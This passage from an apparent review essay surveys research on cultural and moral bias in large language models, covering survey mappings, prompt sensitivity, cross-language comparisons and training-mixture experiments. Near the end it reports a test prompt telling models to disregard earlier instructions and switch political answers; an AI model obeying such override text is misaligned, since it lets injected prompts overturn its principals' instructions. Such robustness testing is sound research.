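*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mapping on five models that anyone can download, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and found much the same tilt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tried it on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two declined too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half.

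It is harder to say whether the tilt has shrunk. Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models average 2.97 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.35 for the GPT models in the earlier study, but individual models range from 0.88 to 6.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest, scores 1.28, closer to the middle than GPT-4o at 3.66, but one model does not establish a trend. On the other axis, the models range from −1.72, on the traditional side, to 3.96, which is very secular. What they share is therefore mainly a leaning towards self-expression, which "Western" describes only loosely. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places a model in yet another group, Catholic Europe, when it is asked to answer as a "typical person", and finds that its answers vary much less than people's do.

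Many users ask chatbots for advice, though most do not give them survey questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and parents who object to a career, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The imagined users came from ten countries. Two other models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey score for the user's country. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey score, by 0.43 points.

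There is reason to doubt the survey scores behind these figures. Jeripity Venkata says that question 75 measures views on gender roles and question 45 measures views on divorce. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same wave of the survey, lists question 75 under trust in institutions and question 45 under traditional authority. The question numbers may only be misprints. If they are not, the study compared advice about marriage with people's opinions on something else, which might also explain why Japan comes out as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. All three models gave more collectivist advice when the user mentioned coming from one of the other countries than in the American baseline, where the user named no country, and this result does not depend on the survey scores.

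### Predicting other people's verdicts

Many of the survey studies test whether a model can predict a population's moral opinions, rather than what verdicts the model gives itself. An anthropologist can report accurately that the people of a village disapprove of divorce without disapproving of it herself. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts Jordanian opinion shows factual knowledge about Jordan, which is little evidence of how it will answer when someone asks whether divorce is wrong.

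Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested how well GPT-3 predicted moral views in 55 countries on 19 topics. They gave it pairs of sentences such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and measured which one the model made more probable. The resulting scores correlated at 0.41 with the countries' averages in the World Values Survey. When they left out the country and compared the model with the moral ratings of English speakers, the correlation was 0.85. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the English speakers had rated many easy items, such as whether one should kill people. But on the same topics, the predictions were also more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest.

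GPT-3 unexpectedly portrayed rich Western countries as more disapproving of homosexuality and divorce than they were, so a model with a Western slant may still describe the West inaccurately. It also portrayed the other countries as more accepting of abortion, political violence and wife-beating than they were.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to a wider range of models. Many of the older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero. Size alone did not help much, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 0.44 while a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored −0.33. GPT-4o did considerably better than most, but this may be partly because the researchers could not see its probabilities and asked it for a numerical rating instead. They also counted "don't know"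 as 0 on a scale that begins at 1, which makes every country look somewhat more disapproving than it is.

Models also tend to understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models described different countries similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every scale. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the topics that most divide countries in the World Values Survey also produced the most varied predictions. They found no such relationship in five small models.

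Wedgwood and colleagues compared asking a model for a prediction with other ways of mentioning a country in a prompt, using 101 questions and four recent models. They told the model that the user came from a certain country, told it to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. For each version, they measured how much closer the model's answer was to the country's actual responses than its ordinary answer in English was. The distances run from 0 to 1, and for questions with ordered answers they are the Wasserstein distances used in the alignment score.

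| Model | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict the country's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers were initially 0.343 away from the countries' answers, so asking it for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap could never close, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with a whole population, and a single answer cannot match people who disagree with each other. In the example about lying to an employer, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.35.

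Predictions improved most on religion and least on matters such as trust in institutions. They improved a lot for Jordan and very little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where GPT-5.4's ordinary answers needed less correction. GPT-5.4 can approximate Jordanians' views better when someone asks it to, but it mostly doesn't when a user only mentions being Jordanian. So when its own verdict differs from the usual Jordanian one, the reason can't just be that its training contained nothing about what Jordanians think.

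### How much depends on the way one asks

A survey can show whose values a model matches only if the model gives reasonably steady answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do, using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. When the researchers didn't press the models to choose, four of the ten never picked an option, and even the model that chose most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Earlier researchers had usually avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose.

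The choice then depended on trivial features of the question. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small model from Mistral did so on 14. The researchers also asked both models to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the free one, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. The reverse never happened. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement, or the free format disagreement, rather than that the models changed their opinion on each statement separately.

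Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries on the same questions. In another experiment, they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. Its answers ranked some nations' lives above others' when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when that option was available.

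Nguyen and Ahmad turned the worry into a ratio, which they calculated for each model and question:

$$\text{noise-to-signal} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers when the same question is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A friendlier or more combative tone could also move a model by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

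This is strong evidence against reading much into a particular model's coordinates, but weaker evidence against the general tilt, because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another. The ratio could be high even if every model gave nearly the same answer and that answer was very far from Nigeria's. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of 29 rewordings, but that count includes moves as small as 9 to 10. The standard deviation was only about 1.2 on a ten-point scale, so many of the changes must have been small, while GPT-4o and three other models kept giving the maximum of 10.

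A model's overall political leaning is more stable than the details of its answers. The two models Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass under all ten rewordings, even though each model's most distant positions were further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on various political tests. Surveys can therefore support a claim about how a model leans over many questions. To support a claim about one verdict, a researcher has to reword that question and check whether the answer stays on the same side.

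Variation in answers that a pollster would treat as noise also counts against the safety of a verdict, as the split answers on euthanasia did. A user who relied on GPT-3.5's verdict about sex outside marriage could have received the opposite verdict by typing "thoughts" instead of "view", even with the same training text.

### What resemblance leaves open

Tao and colleagues attributed the Western tilt to the make-up of the training data. This is plausible, since only about 7% of GPT-3's corpus was in languages other than English, as Ramezani and Xu note. But a survey of finished models cannot confirm it, because other factors might also have produced the tilt.

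Post-training is another possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's tuned models most resembled were similar to the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project, many of whom were young and had degrees. They don't claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for its commercial models. The questionnaire may also contribute. Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Qwen models, trained on a great deal of Chinese text, still fell in the self-expression half of the map. AceGPT, a model with post-training on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that using ten questions in English contributes at least as much to the tilt as the training data does. Their evidence doesn't rule out the training data, however, because Qwen's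 developers also trained it on plenty of English text.

Even if the corpus did cause the resemblance, we could not tell from the surveys which verdicts would change with a different corpus. People in most countries condemn violence against others, but they differ widely over casual sex. A model that condemns violence and accepts casual sex may match a Western population equally well on both questions. Both verdicts would then raise its alignment score equally, even though the verdict on violence might survive almost any change of corpus and the verdict on casual sex might not.

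## Comparisons across languages, developers and models

We can start to find out which verdicts would change with a different corpus by comparing existing languages and models. Chatbots answer in Hindi as well as English, and companies in China, France and the United States have trained their own models. These cases are natural experiments, in which the factor of interest varies without researchers having arranged it. Other factors usually vary too, such as post-training and the laws each developer must obey.

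### The same model in several languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 openly available models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They took some questions from English sources and some from a Chinese one, and translated them into the other languages. A further set, UniMoral, included verdicts from speakers of each language, so a model could score well in Hindi only by agreeing with Hindi speakers.

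The models' verdicts varied a good deal with the language. On UniMoral, their average score for matching people's verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese questions, the models did best in Russian but still scored only 0.51.

The models matched Hindi speakers far less closely than they matched English speakers, which suggests that a prompt in Hindi does not bring out the moral outlook of people who write in Hindi. Much of the variation between languages is probably due to the models' lack of skill in the weaker ones. The reasons one model gave for its verdicts also varied less than one would expect if each language had its own morality. Utilitarian reasons, which appeal to the overall good or harm an act does, were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasons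 of duty came first.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more languages but only one model, OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini. They used 13 questions, shared by the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, about whether acts such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence are justifiable. They asked the model each question ten times in every language the pollsters had used for it. They then scored each country by averaging the model's answers over languages, weighting each language by its share of the questionnaires there.

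The answers differed between languages, but not in the way that countries differ. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost everywhere, more strongly than people do. On subjects such as divorce and homosexuality, its answers in all languages bunched together near the usual Western range. On political violence they spread out more than people's answers, which are uniformly disapproving. (Vicario and colleagues also write that the model was more restrictive than non-Western populations on divorce and similar subjects. This is hard to reconcile with answers near the Western range, since they describe Western populations as the more accepting ones.)

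Some of this convergence follows from the study's design. Egypt and Morocco get identical scores because the pollsters used Arabic in both. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, so it has to be close to Britain's regardless of what Kenyans think. The study therefore shows that the language of a prompt is a poor guide to a country's morals, as one would expect when many countries share that language.

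The best-known positive result concerns cultural psychology more than ethics. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese put more weight on a person's ties to others and explained events more by their context, while those in English were more individualist and analytic. Psychologists have reported the same differences between Chinese and American people.

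Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues used just two models and only 4 to 12 items for each of their seven tasks. Sun and Wang tried similar tasks on eight models, with 30 to 60 items in each of the four main experiments, and found no overall effect of language. Language still affected GPT's answers in two experiments and ERNIE's in one, so the original finding may hold for those models but not generally. Sun and Wang could not repeat the original tasks exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. In one experiment, they also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could easily have hidden any effect of language.

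### Why a new prompt language is not a new corpus

Even a large and reliable effect of language would not be corpus-dependence. Write $\theta(C)$ for the parameters that result from training on a corpus $C$. Asking one model in two languages compares

$$p_{\theta(C)}(\text{verdict} \mid q_{\text{Hindi}}) \quad \text{with} \quad p_{\theta(C)}(\text{verdict} \mid q_{\text{English}})$$

To measure corpus-dependence, one would have to compare

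$$p_{\theta(C)}(\text{verdict} \mid q) \quad \text{with} \quad p_{\theta(C')}(\text{verdict} \mid q)$$

where $C'$ comes from another moral culture. In the first comparison only the question changes. The parameters are the same, and the English part of the corpus helped to set them.

The prompt language does change which part of the corpus has the most influence. Farid and colleagues looked for this effect in OLMo 2, whose training data anyone can search, by finding training documents that contained the same phrases as the model's answers. Among the matching documents with a web address, about 97% of those for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. One large collection of web pages supplied over 90% of all matches for English answers but only 18% for Russian answers. However, only about 3% of the words in the English answers belonged to such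 matches, and a shared phrase does not show that a document caused a verdict.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence about causes. They found that at least 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a public training dataset shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. When they gave a small model further pretraining on scripted articles, its answers became more favourable to China's government, especially in Chinese. They then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Commercial models answering in a country's language portrayed its government more favourably where the state had more control of the media. This result is a correlation, but together with the experiment it suggests that the text available in a language affects answers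 in that language more than answers in others.

Differences between languages can show which of a model's verdicts depend on local text, but agreement is much less informative. If a model condemns child marriage in six languages, including English, authors in all six may condemn it, or English text may have shaped the answers in the other five.

A question's language, like its wording, can make a user's belief unsafe. This can happen if a bilingual user could easily have asked in her other language and received the opposite verdict.

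Comparing models trained separately on single languages comes closer to testing a real change of corpus. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared five such models, for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, with one model trained on those five languages and others. From each model's internal representation of questions like "Should I steal?", they calculated a score from roughly −1 for bad acts to 1 for good ones. The separate models' scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92. The German and English scores correlated at 0.95 in the multilingual model, compared with 0.89 for the separate models, so training on English may have moved the German scores closer to the English ones.

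Correlations of 0.86 and more between models with largely separate corpora are impressive, but the acts were mostly easy to judge, such as killing, stealing and thanking. To get usable scores, the researchers also trained all the models further on translations of the same English dataset, which is not specifically about ethics. Before this step, the scores of the English, Czech and German models had almost no relation to people's judgments. The shared training may only have made an existing moral ordering easier to detect, but it may also have created some of the agreement.

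### Models from different developers

Many comparisons of developers use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues devised. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the concerns more evenly.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six American and Chinese providers on 116 one-sentence scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's answers. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and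 sanctity less severely, with the widest gap for loyalty. Models from the same provider also tended to resemble each other.

For almost every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were furthest from it, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer. This pattern could reflect moral progress, since more capable models are better at most things, or it could come from post-training, since these models are usually newer and their developers have had more time to refine it. Kirgis suggests, for example, that training for honesty might explain the low ratings for disloyalty, because loyalty often conflicts with honesty. The study cannot separate these causes. Comparing small and large models before any post-training would help, because if the pattern were absent there, size alone could not explain it.

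Differences between countries show up most clearly in politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, rather than asking about values directly. Each model then judged how favourable its own description was. Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably, while American models writing in English did the same for Chinese human rights activists and opposition politicians in Hong Kong. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to people associated with minority rights and equality.

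Language and developer both made a difference, which suggests that the text available in a language is only part of the explanation. Either the developers' choice of text or their post-training could account for the rest, and Buyl and colleagues do not try to separate the two. Models from the same country also varied considerably. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were far apart, although both companies are American and presumably had access to much the same English web. A favourable description mixes moral approval with factual claims about what someone did, so two models with the same moral principles could still rate a politician differently.

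### Where models agree

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of agreement among models, tested 28 models on 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of these, human annotators had found one action clearly preferable, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of running her over. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as a choice about whether to help a dying mother end her life. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order of the actions, and took several answers to each version.

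Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. But some commercial models had firm preferences in the ambiguous cases too, and these were often the same. In those cases, the preferences of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated with each other at 0.75 or more, but at no more than 0.28 with those of a second group, which included open models tuned only on academic datasets. The comparison included only models with consistent and decided answers, so random noise is not a good explanation for the low correlations.

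Agreement across developers has persisted, though models have since changed a great deal. In the 2026 conference paper *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek V3 rate 90 scenarios five times each. Repeated ratings were fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.69 to 0.77 for five models and 0.51 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical ratings each time. All six rated breaches of care and fairness worse than breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity, by 0.53 to 0.93 points on a five-point scale. They differed most over breaches of sanctity, which DeepSeek rated 2.92 on average and Gemini 2.36.

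*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten newer models from nine American and Chinese providers, this time based on over 29,000 choices between pairs of options. It converts the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Sanctity came last for every model. Authority came first for eight models and loyalty for the other two, although loyalty had received the mildest ratings in the study by Oliver and colleagues. The order evidently depends on the task, even when the models agree on it. The differences are also small. The average ratings for authority and sanctity are 47 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means that models would choose authority over sanctity about 57% of the time.

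Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and China's Qwen3.5, yes-or-no questions about 100 scenarios. These cover only 70 distinct situations, because some scenarios repeat a situation with different wording or different people. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, and Madur describes agreement on them as near chance.

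That description makes the disagreement sound greater than it was. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree if the models split four to one and four agree if they split three to two. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed over the 21 scenarios, so the models must have split four to one on about 15 of them. Five coins that don't all land the same way would average 4.7 agreeing pairs. When the models reasoned at more length before answering, the average rose to 6.7, though agreement fell on four scenarios. If a user picks one of these chatbots at random, the choice doesn't affect the verdict on most of Madur's scenarios and makes only a modest difference on most of the others.

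Respondents who agree on a verdict can disagree about the reasons for it. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 moral questions to human annotators, three leading models and four smaller open ones. For some questions, the annotators and models also had to choose their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, justice and keeping promises. In the table, 1 means complete agreement on the verdict or complete overlap in the principles chosen.

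| | Between people | Between leading models | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.883 to 0.889 |
| Principles behind judgments of everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind judgments about duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The last figure for verdicts compares each leading model with the majority of the annotators, while the figures for principles compare all seven models with individual people. The leading models agreed with each other on reasons far more than people did. If people reach the same verdicts for many different reasons and the models all use roughly the same reasons, then something the models share, and people don't, must explain the models' agreement.

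### Tracking the truth or sharing a cause

Realists might take all this agreement as a sign that the models are tracking moral truth. Whether it is one depends on how independent the models are. Suppose that each of five models answers a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question correctly 70% of the time, and that both answers seemed equally likely before anyone asked. If the models make their mistakes independently and all five condemn an act, the odds that they are right are

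$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69 \text{ to } 1$$

If instead all five repeat a single source that is right 70% of the time, the odds are still only 7 to 3.

Current models are not independent of one another. Their developers draw on much of the same web text and have similar aims in post-training, such as avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Some also train their models on the answers of other models, as talkie's developers did. The people who write the training text and rate the models' answers also share a human psychology, including sympathy for people in pain and resentment of cheats.

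If models agree because they all learned from human writing, their verdicts could still track moral truth, because that writing might reflect it. Their agreement would then add nothing to whatever authority the writing already had. Similarly, five newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source, but the agency's reporter may have seen the event.

Post-training is the shared cause with the most direct evidence. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that it explained the agreement among their group of commercial models, since most of those models had been trained on human preferences and the open models in the other group had not. Someone who favours tracking could reply that the commercial models were also more capable, and so more likely to find the right answer. To test this, researchers could give the ambiguous scenarios to equally capable models before and after post-training.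 If the models agreed only afterwards, capability would not explain the agreement.

The models' shared habits of justification also suggest that their agreement may come from training rather than moral truth. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that each model's style of moral reasoning was almost the same across six very different dilemmas, and that some models gave lofty justifications that did not fit their choices. Moral truth might explain why several models condemn a betrayal, but it is less clear why it would make them justify every verdict in the same way. Training models to give answers that raters like could easily have that effect.

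Ruling out shared text as the reason models agree would require models trained on corpora that have no authors in common and post-trained separately, by people who have not seen each other's guidelines. Hämmerl and colleagues did part of this, but mostly with acts that nearly everyone already judges alike. A more informative test would use questions that divided the writers in each corpus, or on which the model's verdict went against most of them. If the models learn only to repeat the majority view in their text, each should give the majority view of its own corpus. If several unrelated models departed from their majorities in the same direction, shared text and shared post-training could not explain it.

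Human psychology could still explain why models trained on unrelated corpora agree. Authors in every culture describe suffering, and a model might learn from these descriptions a concern for victims that the society's official morality left out. A realist may well regard this concern as how people perceive moral truth, while a sceptic will regard it as a product of evolution that people would have even if there were no moral truths. Comparing more models won't settle this, because every corpus has human authors and the basic moral truths, if there are any, are the same for all of them. Researchers can, however, look for shared mistakes. If models with unrelated corpora all changed their verdict on an act because of something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and changed it in the same direction as people do, moral truth could not explain the agreement.

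## Experiments that change the training data

Comparing finished models does not show how much of the difference between them comes from their training text. Researchers can learn more by examining a model's training data, if the developer has published it, or by changing the data and training again.

### Political documents in published corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data of three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their data did not overlap. The researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from the larger datasets and used two language models to label the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as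 right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. In two OLMo post-training datasets, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3. The labels are imperfect. In a test on news articles, the method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, and law and order. A dataset's stance on an issue was

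$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents supporting the policy and $O$ the number opposing it. To find a model's stance, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and asked about each in 72 versions, 30 times per version. The correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset. The lowest, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were invalid.

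This is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per issue, and the issues are not independent, since people who favour more welfare spending also tend to favour environmental protection and oppose strict limits on migration. Suppose a dataset has a stance of 0.6 on each of four left-wing policies and −0.3 on each of four right-wing ones, while a model has stances of 0.2 and −0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, even though only two distinct points appear among the eight. For the same reason, almost any left-leaning model would correlate highly with almost any left-leaning dataset.

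The datasets are also too similar to show whether a model's training text affects its answers. Stances in the four pretraining datasets correlated at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably have matched OLMo's text about as well as its own. Testing for an effect requires a model whose text leans the other way, and none of the three models was trained on such text. Ceron and colleagues accept that the link they found is associative and not causal.

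### Eleven mixtures of opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training examples. They used the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of each set for training, with every question reworded 25 times, and held back the other half.

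They then built eleven versions of each training set, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same, so large and regular differences between the resulting models must come from the answers.

Liu and colleagues used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question (eight in this study), and training favours those that earn more reward than the others. They combined these methods into five paths, each beginning with supervised fine-tuning. In the main experiment, the last stage used the mixture under test and any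 earlier stage used a balanced one. They applied every path to three small models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

Let $p$ be the share of training answers from the first group, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model's most probable answer matches each group's most common answer. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

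so 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the imbalance in its examples:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For example, when 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama's agreement score after supervised fine-tuning alone was 0.72, meaning that 72% of its answers that matched one party or the other matched the Democrats. The amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% of the training answers were Democratic, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction.

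There is a fairly simple reason to expect this. Suppose a model meets the same question many times, with the Democratic answer in a share $p$ of cases. If it gives that answer the probability $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. A model that learned perfectly from a 60% majority would therefore give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6. But that answer would then be the most probable one on every question, and the agreement score would be 1. (Real training sets are messier. If the answers were divided at random, about 15 questions in 100 would by chance have more Republican than Democratic answers among their 25 rewordings.)

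When Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only the most probable answer, amplification was smaller but still positive, so some of it comes from the scoring method. Counting only the most probable answer is arguably more relevant to moral verdicts, because a verdict is the side on which most of a model's answers fall. A modest majority in the examples can therefore completely determine the verdict on a question.

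The table gives each path's amplification, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. The largest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
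| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On the covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path. It was weakest when GRPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO learns from differences in reward. If all eight of a model's answers choose the same option, they earn similar rewards, so GRPO has little to learn from. DPO tends to leave a model choosing the same option almost every time, which may be why GRPO had so little effect after it.

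Agreement on the other questions also moved towards the group that supplied more of the answers, despite the negative figures. Most of this movement came as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and agreement moved less than the share did. Training on 100 questions that divide the parties thus changed a model's answers to 100 others. This makes it harder to trace a verdict to its source, since the examples responsible may not mention the subject.

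When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training data, without exaggerating them. Liu and colleagues had told GPT-5.4 which answer to support before it wrote the reasoning for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The models had therefore practised arguing for an assigned conclusion, so the result does not show that reasoning helps a model correct for one-sided examples.

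Repeating the party experiment with three random seeds, which affect such things as the order of the examples, changed the agreement score only modestly. Its typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and path, or roughly one to eight answers out of 100. But individual verdicts can change even when the score is stable. Two models that each match the Democrats on 72 questions and the Republicans on 28 could still disagree with each other on as many as 56. Whether a particular verdict can be relied on depends on how often it changes when training is repeated, which an average over 100 questions does not show.

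### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested how well developers can change a model's political leaning by training it further. They began with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. This earlier training made little difference to a second round of supervised fine-tuning, which could bring every version to 0.5 with a mixture of 40% to 60% Democratic answers.

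It mattered much more with the other methods. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the extreme models became neutral only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the opposing party. When DPO and then GRPO followed the original fine-tuning, no mixture in the last stage could restore equal agreement for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models.

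A model's training history also affected how easily a prompt could reverse its answers. In one test, the prompt told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Llama models that were neutral after both training stages switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that were Republican after the first stage and neutral after the second switched only 7%. An ordinary survey would miss this difference because both kinds of model would look equally balanced.

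### Which stage sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models' positions changed during post-training. At intervals, they asked four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o rated how much each reply expressed support, opposition or neutrality on the topic.

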